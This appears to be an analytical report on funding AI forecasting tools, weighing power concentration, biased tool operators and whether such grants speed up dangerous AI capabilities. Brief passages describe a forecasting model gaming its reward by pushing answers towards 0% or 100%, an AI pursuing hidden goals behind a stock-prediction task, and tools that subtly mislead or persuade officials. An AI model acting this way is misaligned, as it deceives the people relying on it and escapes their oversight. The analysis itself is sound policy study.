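A forecast is more useful to people who can act on it. Suppose a system correctly predicts that an AI treaty will collapse within a year. A chip manufacturer can change its production plans and a government can prepare for its rivals' next move, but most citizens can do very little with it. A grant for forecasting tools could therefore increase the influence of people who already have a lot of it.

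Powerful organisations can also afford better forecasts. The best systems need computing power, private data and skilled staff, and an organisation that profits from its forecasts can spend the profits on improving them. Forethought uses the term "epistemic power concentration" for the result, in which whoever has the best tools turns better information into money or political success and so stays ahead. It was only "somewhat worried" about this, and more worried about trust lock-in and tools that mislead people without anyone noticing. 80,000 Hours accepts that groups with better forecasting or negotiation tools could gain an unfair advantage over groups without them, and that in an extreme case the tools might help someone seize power.

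### How an advantage could grow

Whether a company's lead grows depends on how quickly rivals can copy its methods. If reinvested profits add 30% a year to the lead and copying removes 20%, a six-month lead grows to almost 16 months over a decade. If copying removes 60% a year instead, the lead shrinks to about five days over the same period.

Competitors can probably copy forecasting software quickly, since some of the best tournament bots took less than 40 hours to build. Private data, such as a government's intercepted messages, takes much longer to copy. Accuracy is also limited, because some events are unpredictable however good the system is. But an organisation can keep gaining money and influence after its forecasts have stopped improving.

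Hedge funds provide some evidence of this. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that funds that adopted generative AI after ChatGPT's release earned 2–4% a year more than funds that didn't, beyond what market movements and risk would explain. With an extra 3% a year, a fund would be about a third larger after ten years than an otherwise identical rival. The funds used AI for many kinds of analysis, so these returns don't show what forecasting systems alone are worth.

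A private system can be profitable even if it is less accurate than a public source. On questions from prediction markets, Bridgewater's system was slightly less accurate than the market price, but *AIA Forecaster* reports that a combination of the two beat the price alone. Only someone with such a system can combine its forecasts with the public price.

### Advantages over rivals

In treaty talks, a government with a very good forecasting system might predict which concessions each of the others would accept. The treaty could still make everyone safer, but its terms would favour the best-informed government. In trading, the better forecaster's extra profit is mostly other traders' loss, although society gets more accurate prices. Sheng and colleagues found that hedge funds' use of AI made prices reflect information better, but at first widened the gap between what different investors knew.

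Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of Preseen, which makes one of these systems, sees the same problem. He told the news agency AFP, in an article published by The Straits Times, that AI systems would soon dominate prediction markets, and that it might then be too late for ordinary investors, who can't afford expensive AI tools, to make money there. He also said he was "a little bit scared" that Russia or China might have better systems.

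Governments have secret data that no start-up can buy. SCSP's *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), a proposal from an American policy group on technology and national security, recommends training a set of models on data at different levels of classification. Analysts would compare the models' outputs with one another and with other evidence. Later, the government would build a simulation of the forces that make countries more or less stable. If the simulation worked, its forecasts would rest partly on evidence that citizens, journalists and smaller allies could not see.

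### Rulers and citizens

A government can also use forecasts against its own people. In The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict*, Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the UN Development Programme, warned that some regimes would respond to a prediction of unrest by cracking down early, whether or not the prediction was right.

Even an apparently accurate system would lead such a regime to punish many districts that would have stayed quiet. Suppose unrest will break out in 20 of a country's 1,000 districts next month. The system flags 16 of them, but it also flags 49 (5%) of the other 980, so about three quarters of the flagged districts would have had no unrest. After a crackdown, nobody could easily tell which districts would have stayed quiet, so the regime might credit the system with preventing uprisings that were never going to happen.

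Scognamillo thought existing models were useful only once fighting had started, and unreliable at predicting new conflicts. This limits how much the models can help a regime find its opponents, but a regime can still act on a bad forecast if it believes it.

Rulers could gain even more if citizens' information gets worse at the same time. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* describes states or private groups using AI to monitor people's communications and punish unwelcome ways of thinking. It also discusses an elite that keeps good tools for itself and deliberately leaves everyone else confused. Forethought wasn't sure this was more likely than the elite misleading itself too, because the elite's AI systems would learn from the public information it had corrupted.

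### Whoever runs a trusted tool

The company or government that runs a popular forecasting tool can influence everyone who relies on it. Suppose an operator opposes a treaty and makes its system output 40% whenever the true chance of a violation is 30%. To detect the bias, a user would need about 84 such questions to resolve, which is more than any treaty will produce. At that number, the average error would be twice its standard error (4 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.1² = 84). The system's overall record would hardly change either if the operator left its forecasts of elections and oil prices alone.

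Trust lock-in would make such an operator hard to replace, because people tend to trust tools that many others use. Forethought describes two ways this could go wrong. Someone with an agenda could offer a tool that looks neutral but manipulates its users. More likely, a mediocre tool could become popular before better ones exist, and then recommend itself over its rivals because that is good for business.

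Forecasting should be less prone to lock-in than fact-checking, because a newcomer can demonstrate its accuracy on public questions. But that takes many questions, such as the roughly 900 a developer needed in the earlier example to confirm an improvement of 0.01 in Brier score. A public benchmark can supply that many, while a ministry that scores only its own forecasts might take years to collect enough.

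Contracts and technical connections can also keep a supplier in place. TechRadar's *Palantir to continue UK Ministry of Defense work in new three-year deal* reports that the UK Ministry of Defence gave the American data company Palantir a £240.6 million contract without competition, under an exemption for defence and security. The ministry said the software had to work with the Palantir systems of NATO and other allies. This practical reason to stay with Palantir gets stronger as more allies buy the same product. The contract covers data analysis for military decisions in general, and it is unconfirmed whether this includes forecasting.

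### Who uses the tools now

The trading firms described earlier are among the main users, and Mantic's co-founder told AFP that some of its customers already consult the system when they trade. Armed forces also buy related products. Seerist (2025), an American company that sells AI analysis of security threats, announced agreements with a US military service and a military command. It says it has more than 500 customers, including over 50 government agencies and a quarter of the 100 largest American companies. The announcement didn't give prices or show that the predictions were accurate.

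Public bodies use conflict-forecasting models too. Most of the systems below learn patterns from data on past violence, so they differ from the language-model forecasters that compete in tournaments.

| User | System | Access or terms |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge funds and other traders | Mantic and in-house systems | Private |
| A US military service and a military command | Seerist | Organisation-wide licences, prices unconfirmed |
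| British defence ministry | Palantir | £240.6 million over three years, without a competition |
| German defence ministry | Prediction hub at a military university in Munich | In development in 2026 |
| UN agencies and the Dutch foreign ministry | CAST, from the non-profit ACLED | Publicly available |
| UN Development Programme and the EU's diplomatic service | VIEWS, from a peace research institute in Oslo | Publicly available |

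Most of the users in the table are governments, international bodies or investors, though some are less powerful. It is unconfirmed whether any legislature, court or national audit office regularly uses an AI forecasting system. If they don't, they may lack staff with time to ask good questions, or the authority to act on the answers. FutureSearch charges $8 an answer, which suggests that price isn't the obstacle.

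There is less evidence about AI companies. *Powerful Predictions* reports that Anthropic's safety policy relies on informal forecasts of how much its models will improve between tests, but this doesn't show that the company uses a specialized AI forecaster. In his Forethought piece, Finnveden wanted these companies to start working on such tools early, partly to improve their leaders' decisions.

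His advice conflicts with the aim of spreading power. A funder who wants forecasts to influence decisions will naturally help ministers and chief executives, and the more useful that help is, the further ahead of everyone else it puts them.

### Whether AI narrows gaps in skill

AI could still reduce inequality if it helped weak forecasters more than strong ones. Schoenegger and colleagues predicted this in their trial of AI assistants for forecasting, described earlier, but didn't find it. The assistant that followed superforecasters' methods cut errors by 0.21 on their scale for the less skilled half of participants and by almost the same amount for the more skilled half (*p* = 0.951 for the difference), so the gap between the halves barely changed.

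That result is imprecise, because the margin of error on the difference was about 0.12 either way, more than half the size of the benefit. Schoenegger and colleagues also had to divide participants by skill using only three questions, such as whether petrol would cost more than $4 a gallon, so many people probably ended up in the wrong half.

Studies of other kinds of work have mixed results. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that AI narrowed the gap between more and less educated people when everyone had the same access, but didn't close it, because more educated people used the tool somewhat better. The paper also cites evidence that educated workers and managers already use AI more, which could widen the gap outside an experiment. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) found that students with high grades gained no more than others,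 but students who were good at working with AI gained much more.

The review *AI and jobs* (2025) looked at four randomized trials of complex tasks. AI sometimes helped weaker performers most, but gaps were more likely to persist or grow when the task was ambiguous or needed judgement. Forecasting whether a treaty will hold is such a task. The trials also gave participants a tool directly, while the objection is mainly about organisations that start with different tools, data and staff.

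### Error and malice

80,000 Hours' main reply is that few people want to cause harm. It argues that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding a situation, failing to foresee the consequences or missing a compromise, and that better tools would help with all three. It adds that people may become more cooperative if they expect AI to make everyone much richer.

The reply is plausible for many wars and failed policies, but it is based on how many people mean well and leaves out how much harm each person could do. Suppose 95 of 100 users mean well, and the tool helps each of them avoid one unit of harm. If it lets each of the other five do more than 19 extra units of harm, it does more harm than good. A dictator who uses forecasts to stay in power could easily do more than that.

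People also cause much harm knowingly but without malice. 80,000 Hours attributes river pollution mainly to failures of fact-checking, prediction or negotiation, but a company may pollute simply because the damage falls on other people. Better forecasts could help such a company predict when inspectors will come.

Some critics therefore argue that forecasting helps good and bad projects alike. 80,000 Hours partly accepts this. It says some tools may favour harmful uses, and cites the programmer Vitalik Buterin's argument that universal cooperation would be good but that each step towards more cooperation need not be. The same seems true of foresight, which could make the world better if everyone had it but worse if only one government did. So even if most people are decent, funders can't assume a tool will do good without knowing who will be able to use it.

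### Shared forecasts between rivals

Forecasts could help rivals avoid a conflict that both would regret. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* suggests that AI systems with strong track records could bring the parties' expectations closer. The political scientist James Fearon, whom 80,000 Hours cites, argued that leaders often choose war over a less harmful settlement because they struggle to share information or make promises that others will believe.

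Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 to each of them, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. State A thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, so it expects 70 from a war and will accept nothing less. State B thinks A's chance is only 40%, so B expects 50 from a war and will concede at most 50, and they can't agree. If both accept a forecast that A has a 60% chance, A will settle for 50 or more and B will concede up to 70, so a peaceful deal is possible.

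The forecast helps a little even if only A believes it, because the least A would accept then falls to 50, which is the most B would concede. So a private tool can make peace more likely when it corrects its owner's overconfidence.

But accurate shared forecasts can also make war more likely. Suppose both states learn that A's chance of winning a war will rise from 60% to 90% in five years. B can expect 30 from fighting now. If B waits, A will insist on at least 80, leaving B at most 20. Unless A can convincingly promise not to use its future strength, or B values the years of peace enough, B has a reason to attack first.

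Rival countries would also have to trust the same system. Neither would want to give it secret military information, and each would suspect the other of feeding it false data. Shared forecasts seem more practical for questions with public evidence, such as how a cap on computing power would affect each country's economy.

### What open access can do

Open access could make abuses of power easier to notice. Forethought's summary of its strategic awareness tools describes a world where everyone has professional-quality political analysis, so self-serving acts become obvious. The forum post *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power* argues that a would-be autocrat would struggle to win a referendum or a legislative majority if citizens correctly understood their own interests. The post acknowledges that a sufficiently powerful executive could ignore public opinion and present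 its takeover as already complete. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar described another possibility, in which a few oligarchs make the important decisions and voters go along with it because they are getting richer.

Access to the same software may not benefit everyone equally. ChatGPT was available to almost any investor, yet Sheng and colleagues found that hedge funds gained from adopting generative AI and other kinds of funds didn't. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that smaller, younger and less active hedge funds didn't gain either. They attributed the advantage partly to funds' AI specialists. Publishing a forecasting tool's code may similarly do little for a campaign group that has nobody to run it.

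Publishing the forecasts themselves would require less skill from readers. *The near term potential of AI forecasting for public* supports public forecasts partly because private information may never reach people who could use it. But it notes that the most valuable questions are hard, and that answering them is more like a research project than a few hours of forecasting. Someone has to pay for that work even if the software is free.

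Publishing forecasts openly can also expose vulnerable people. When the UN's migration agency forecast that drought, floods and fighting would displace 304,362 people in Somalia over three months, it published the results in less geographical detail than it had available. A more detailed map could guide an armed group as well as aid workers. A sensible rule is to publish methods and accuracy scores widely but restrict detailed forecasts of where particular people will be in danger.

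### What the remedies would cost

Open tools are cheap when software is the main expense, as the low cost of the winning Metaculus Cup bot suggests. Good data costs much more. ACLED pays some 150 researchers around the world to record riots, attacks and government crackdowns, which would cost $4.5 million a year at an assumed average of $30,000 each. A funder who wants public tools to compete with private ones may therefore achieve more by supporting a shared dataset than by paying for another bot. Support also has to last, since people can no longer ask new questions on the public forecasting platform that RAND closed.

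Public-interest developers would have less reason to flatter users or sell the best version to the highest bidder. Forethought thinks the developer's incentives matter because they affect prices, access and many small design choices. Such a developer would need millions of dollars a year to compete with companies like Mantic, and independent testing is cheaper. In his Forethought piece, Finnveden suggested an organisation that evaluates how truthful popular AI systems are. A similar body could look for biased forecasts by asking each of three commercial systems 100 sensitive questions a month. At $8 an answer, the forecasts would cost $28,800 a year, and staff to write the questions and investigate suspicious differences would cost several times that.

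An audit trail would record the exact question, the model version, the sources it read, each separate forecast and any later adjustment. If an operator had quietly raised its forecasts of treaty violations, an auditor could find the change without waiting for 84 results. Storing the records is cheap, but protecting them is expensive because they would show what a government was worried about. Auditors with security clearance could inspect them and publish only their conclusions. The audit works only if the operator can't edit the log. Even then, a log of sources and settings wouldn't reveal a bias that training had put into the model.

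Buyers can also protect themselves by making suppliers easier to replace. LBC's *British AI firms handed first contracts in £180m government scheme* reports that the British start-up Arondite will receive £3.1 million, about 1.3% of the value of Palantir's contract, for a project that lets the defence ministry switch between companies' AI models without rebuilding the systems underneath. The project is for military AI in general, but a ministry could require the same of a forecasting system, including the right to take the ministry's questions and past forecasts to a new supplier.

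Legislatures and watchdogs need people as well as software. In an interview with Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, Hadshar supported giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want many parties, within and across countries, to keep access to frontier AI. A small forecasting unit for a parliamentary committee might employ two analysts, at an assumed cost of $150,000 each, and buy 2,500 answers at $8 each. It would cost $320,000 a year, about 0.3% of what the British defence ministry pays Palantir annually.

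The unit would still have less information than the ministry it was checking, unless the law gave it access to classified evidence. But it could publish its own forecast before a vote on the treaty and ask ministers to explain why theirs differed.

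## Whether the funding speeds up dangerous capabilities

A grant for a forecasting tool could also bring forward the AI it is meant to prepare people for. In the earlier timing model, a grant that makes the tool three months earlier and the danger one month earlier gains only two months, and everyone else working on safety loses a month. 80,000 Hours discusses this objection in its career profile. The speed-up could happen in four ways:

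- Training data and methods made for forecasting could improve AI models at other tasks.
- A forecasting benchmark could lead developers to improve more general abilities.
- Better forecasting could help AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, to plan.
- Publicity could draw more investment into AI.

### Training that carries over to other tasks

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, tested whether training a model to forecast helps with other tasks. They used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 short-answer questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. They then used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model, which rivaled much larger models at forecasting. Its calibration also improved on three tests that don't involve forecasting: SimpleQA (factual questions),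 GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro (both hard academic questions).

Chandak and colleagues claim better calibration on those three tests, not more right answers. A model that gets 60 answers out of 100 right would still get 60 right, but better calibration would help it tell which 40 to doubt. They suggest that such a model could reply "I do not know" whenever it gives its answer less than a 10% chance of being right. That makes the model safer to rely on, but also more useful to a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

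Other training studies have measured only forecasting. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three small models 500 questions each evening about the next day's events, then trained them on the outcomes. After eight days, the models forecast better in most subjects. They also improved on multiple-choice and numerical questions, though they had practised only on yes-or-no ones. These results don't show that the models became better at coding or biology. The experiments ran on two Nvidia A100 processors, so researchers can do this work without a large grant.

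Research on reinforcement learning in other subjects gives mixed evidence on whether gains in one subject transfer to others. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compares models trained on identical data by reinforcement learning and by imitating worked answers. The reinforcement-learning models did well across many subjects, while the others sometimes lost general abilities. But *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), which covers models trained in six domains, reports that the effects depended more on the domain than researchers had thought. For example, choosing training problems by difficulty improved results within a domain but harmed transfer to others.

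Forecasting may transfer less than mathematics because its feedback is noisy. A model that gives a fair die a one-in-six chance of landing on six is right, but it loses points whenever a six comes up. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) imitated this noise with school mathematics. He treated each correct answer between 25 and 75 as a percentage chance and rewarded the model according to a random yes or no drawn with that chance. In one run, the model learned almost as if it had seen the true answers, but in another, its results were closer to those of a model rewarded only for correct formatting.

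*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* adds that a forecasting model can earn rewards without reasoning well, by moving its answers towards 0% or 100%. In mathematics and coding, a model can rarely reach the right answer without good reasoning.

Yet some of these researchers hope that training AI to forecast will improve its other abilities, which is what critics fear. Levy presents forecasting as a possible step from AI that excels at mathematics and code to more general AI. Chandak and colleagues think that training at a larger scale might improve how models reason about uncertainty, look for information and update their beliefs. They released their data, code and models, so anyone can try this. The previous section recommended open release as a way to spread power, but it also gives more people whatever helps build stronger models.

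Forecasts of which research ideas will work can be used directly in AI development. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that predicts which of two AI research ideas will work better before anyone runs the experiment. Leading models without special training did no better than chance. After training on about 7,000 pairs of ideas, the system was right 77% of the time on later pairs and 63.6% of the time in a further test of generalization. A laboratory that could test only one idea from each pair would therefore pick the better one more often than if it chose at random. The developers propose using the system to rank ideas in automated research. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to 11,488 pairs.

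An official deciding about a treaty doesn't need this tool, so a funder can refuse to pay for it. But AI companies could still adapt methods that a grantee published for other forecasts.

### Benchmarks that developers train for

In its call for proposals, Coefficient Giving acknowledged that its grants might speed up AI by producing training data or encouraging developers to improve their benchmark scores. If developers compete on the benchmarks it funds, as it hoped, the risk depends on which abilities a good score requires.

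Researchers already use forecasting benchmarks to improve their training methods. *AlphaBet* (2026) reports gains on Forecast-Dojo and FutureX, a benchmark of live questions for AI agents. Chandak and colleagues also tested their model on FutureX. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind rank near the top of ForecastBench, so at least some leading companies pay attention to these scores.

There is much less reason to think the benchmarks have sped up AI in general. When ForecastBench began, its developers found that models with more training compute or higher ratings in general conversation made better forecasts. Forecasting seems to have improved mostly because general models did. The correlation doesn't rule out that the benchmarks had some influence on general models, but companies had far stronger commercial reasons to improve those models. No company is confirmed to have changed how it trains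 a leading model because of a forecasting benchmark.

A funder could lower the risk by paying for benchmarks that give every system the same documents and score only its probabilities. These would reward calibration more than skill at using the web. But an official would learn less from them about how a complete tool would perform, because it would also have to find its own evidence.

### Forecasts as part of a plan

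Forecasting and planning overlap because a planner has to predict what each action would lead to. An agent that assigns each outcome *o* a value *U*(*o*) should choose the action *a* with the highest total of *P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*) over all outcomes. *P*(*o* | *a*) is a conditional forecast, like an official's forecast of how each inspection clause would affect a treaty. A system that supplies these probabilities to the official could also supply them to an AI agent trying to avoid the inspections.

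80,000 Hours accepts that better forecasting might dangerously improve AI planning. Researchers are already adding prediction to agents without forecasting grants. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) adds predictions to an agent's training records and tests the result on web search and mathematics. Those predictions concern the agent's own task, whereas a government's forecasting tool predicts events in the world. Training on world events might make agents better at planning other tasks, but this is unconfirmed.

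Forecasting systems are becoming more like agents. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes training a 35-billion-parameter model to search for its own evidence. The model became more accurate, its calibration error fell by 31%, and it made 2.25 searches per attempt, down from 3.8. The developers suggest letting future versions build and run their own quantitative models.

A forecasting system can make a poor forecast because it missed useful evidence or because it turned good evidence into the wrong probability. *AlphaBet* separates these causes by swapping the evidence gathered by different versions of its system, and finds that training improved both evidence gathering and the probabilities drawn from it. Finding evidence is useful to almost any agent, including a dangerous one. Reporting accurate probabilities mostly helps people judge when to trust a system, so philanthropic funding for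 it is easier to defend.

Coefficient Giving responded to this concern by defining its call so that it didn't encourage agentic or deceptive capabilities, and by favouring tools that improve people's understanding. The exclusion clearly covers a system that sends messages or makes trades on its own, but it is harder to apply to a forecasting system that decides what to search for and starts subagents, as several of the best now do. The call also invited tools that tailor explanations to each decision-maker. A tool that learns which explanations ministers accept could become good at persuading them even when its forecasts are wrong.

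80,000 Hours advises people to prefer lower-risk tools, and considers fact-checkers much safer to build than tools for strategic planning or persuasion. Following this advice strictly would help a funder avoid speeding up dangerous AI, but it would also mean giving up much of the benefit of forecasting and strategy tools. For example, a fact-checker can confirm what a minister said about inspections under a treaty without estimating whether the treaty will survive.

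In his 2024 piece for Forethought, Finnveden worried that someone could train an AI to predict the stock market, and that it might develop powerful ways of understanding the world while its developers saw only a list of prices. The AI could then pursue its own goals using an understanding that people couldn't use for theirs. He therefore wanted research on getting models to reveal what they know, and on whether people notice when an AI adviser is subtly misleading them.

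### Publicity and investment

Forethought accepts that a successful AI application can speed up the arrival of advanced AI by creating hype and attracting money, but points out that it would also delay that arrival by drawing talented people away from other AI work. For applications peripheral to AI research, such as negotiation tools, Forethought expects the net effect to be very small. It is more concerned about tools that automate research in one field, because their methods may help automate research in others.

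The forecasting companies described earlier may be examples of both effects. Mantic's result in the Metaculus Cup may have helped it raise money. But its founder came from Google DeepMind, and the founders of Sooth Labs came from Meta. If these people would otherwise have been building more powerful general models, their companies may have slowed that work slightly. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is larger.

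80,000 Hours thinks any extra hype would be insignificant compared with the billions of dollars already going into advanced AI. But it also lists attracting investment as a benefit of an early project. Both claims can be true if the new money goes to forecasting companies and makes a large difference to them but very little to AI as a whole, but they would conflict if a forecasting success mainly persuaded investors to back general models.

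Some publicity is intentional, such as the early demonstrations that Finnveden recommended. A company impressed by a demonstration might move staff from coding systems to forecasting, as Finnveden would like, or it might hire more people and work on both.

### What $10 million can speed up

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to figures the Financial Times compiled and Tom's Hardware reported. Coefficient Giving planned to give at most $10 million, or about 0.001% of that.

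The comparison makes the grants look smaller than they are, because much of the companies' investment pays for data centres that serve customers. Even if only a twentieth of the investment advances AI research, $10 million equals just about two and a half hours of that research spending.

Spending is a poor measure of influence when an idea can spread for free. Levy notes that Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, uses about 40% less memory than an older method because it doesn't need another model to estimate how well each attempt should do. Levy, Han and colleagues, and Chandak and colleagues all used GRPO. If a forecasting grant produced an idea that made a year of AI investment just 0.3% more effective, it could bring progress forward by about a day.

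Besides citing the size of its budget, Coefficient Giving argued that its grants would support "downstream tasks rather than fundamental model improvements" and could make models more transparent and truthful. Most scaffolding fits the quoted description, but training on forecasting questions fits it less well because it changes the model itself and uses the same methods companies use to improve general reasoning.

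Forethought leaves open the possibility that some useful tools speed up AI. It proposes weighing the benefit of having a tool earlier against the loss of time to prepare for advanced AI. In the earlier worked example, getting a tool three months sooner lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.083 percentage points. If each month of lost preparation time raises the risk by 0.5 percentage points, the grant does more harm than good if it speeds up the arrival of advanced AI by more than about five days. If the strategy's other conditions have only a 21% chance of all holding, the limit falls to about one day.

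If AI progress depended only on spending, a $10 million programme would speed it up by between seven minutes and two and a half hours. To reach the one-day limit, the programme would need at least ten times the effect of ordinary research spending. An unusually good idea could do that, but most grants won't produce one. The programme's small size is therefore a better reason to expect little speedup from a simpler interface or a collection of forecasts than from a new training method that any AI company could copy.

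The limit also depends on how much an extra month of preparation is worth. Someone who thinks a month reduces the risk by 5 points would accept only a tenth as much acceleration. Forethought adds that the balance may change over time, because going without protective tools becomes more harmful as AI applications shape more of the world.

### From Epoch AI to Mechanize

The clearest case of people moving from forecasting research to building capabilities comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies and forecasts AI progress. In April 2025, Epoch co-founder Tamay Besiroglu left with his colleagues Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Mechanize set out to build simulated workplaces, tests and training data that would help AI agents learn people's jobs.

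Epoch had received much of its money from Open Philanthropy, which also funded work on AI risk, and some people who had valued Epoch's research criticized the new company. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, praised the founders' earlier work but said he was sad to see what they were doing next. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind the forum LessWrong, thought the move nearly confirmed that Epoch's research was contributing to work on frontier capabilities.

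The case shows that funding for forecasting research can train people who later try to speed up AI. Researchers who measure AI progress learn which tasks current models fail at and how to write tests that software can grade. Both are useful to a company that makes training tasks for AI agents. Designing forecasting questions that a program can generate and score requires some of the same skills.

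The Epoch example is weaker evidence about the tools this strategy would fund, because Epoch's researchers mostly forecast AI progress themselves rather than building AI systems that forecast. Mechanize's founders might have gone to an AI company sooner if Epoch hadn't existed, and it is unconfirmed whether Mechanize has made advanced AI arrive earlier. The founders also believed faster automation would greatly benefit people, so they weren't simply careless about a risk that they and their critics both recognized.

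People also move in the other direction, as Gooen did when he left QURI for an AI safety job. Funders can't control where grantees work next, but they can ask applicants what they think about faster AI progress. They can also decide whether a project must release its training tasks publicly or may share them only with independent testers.
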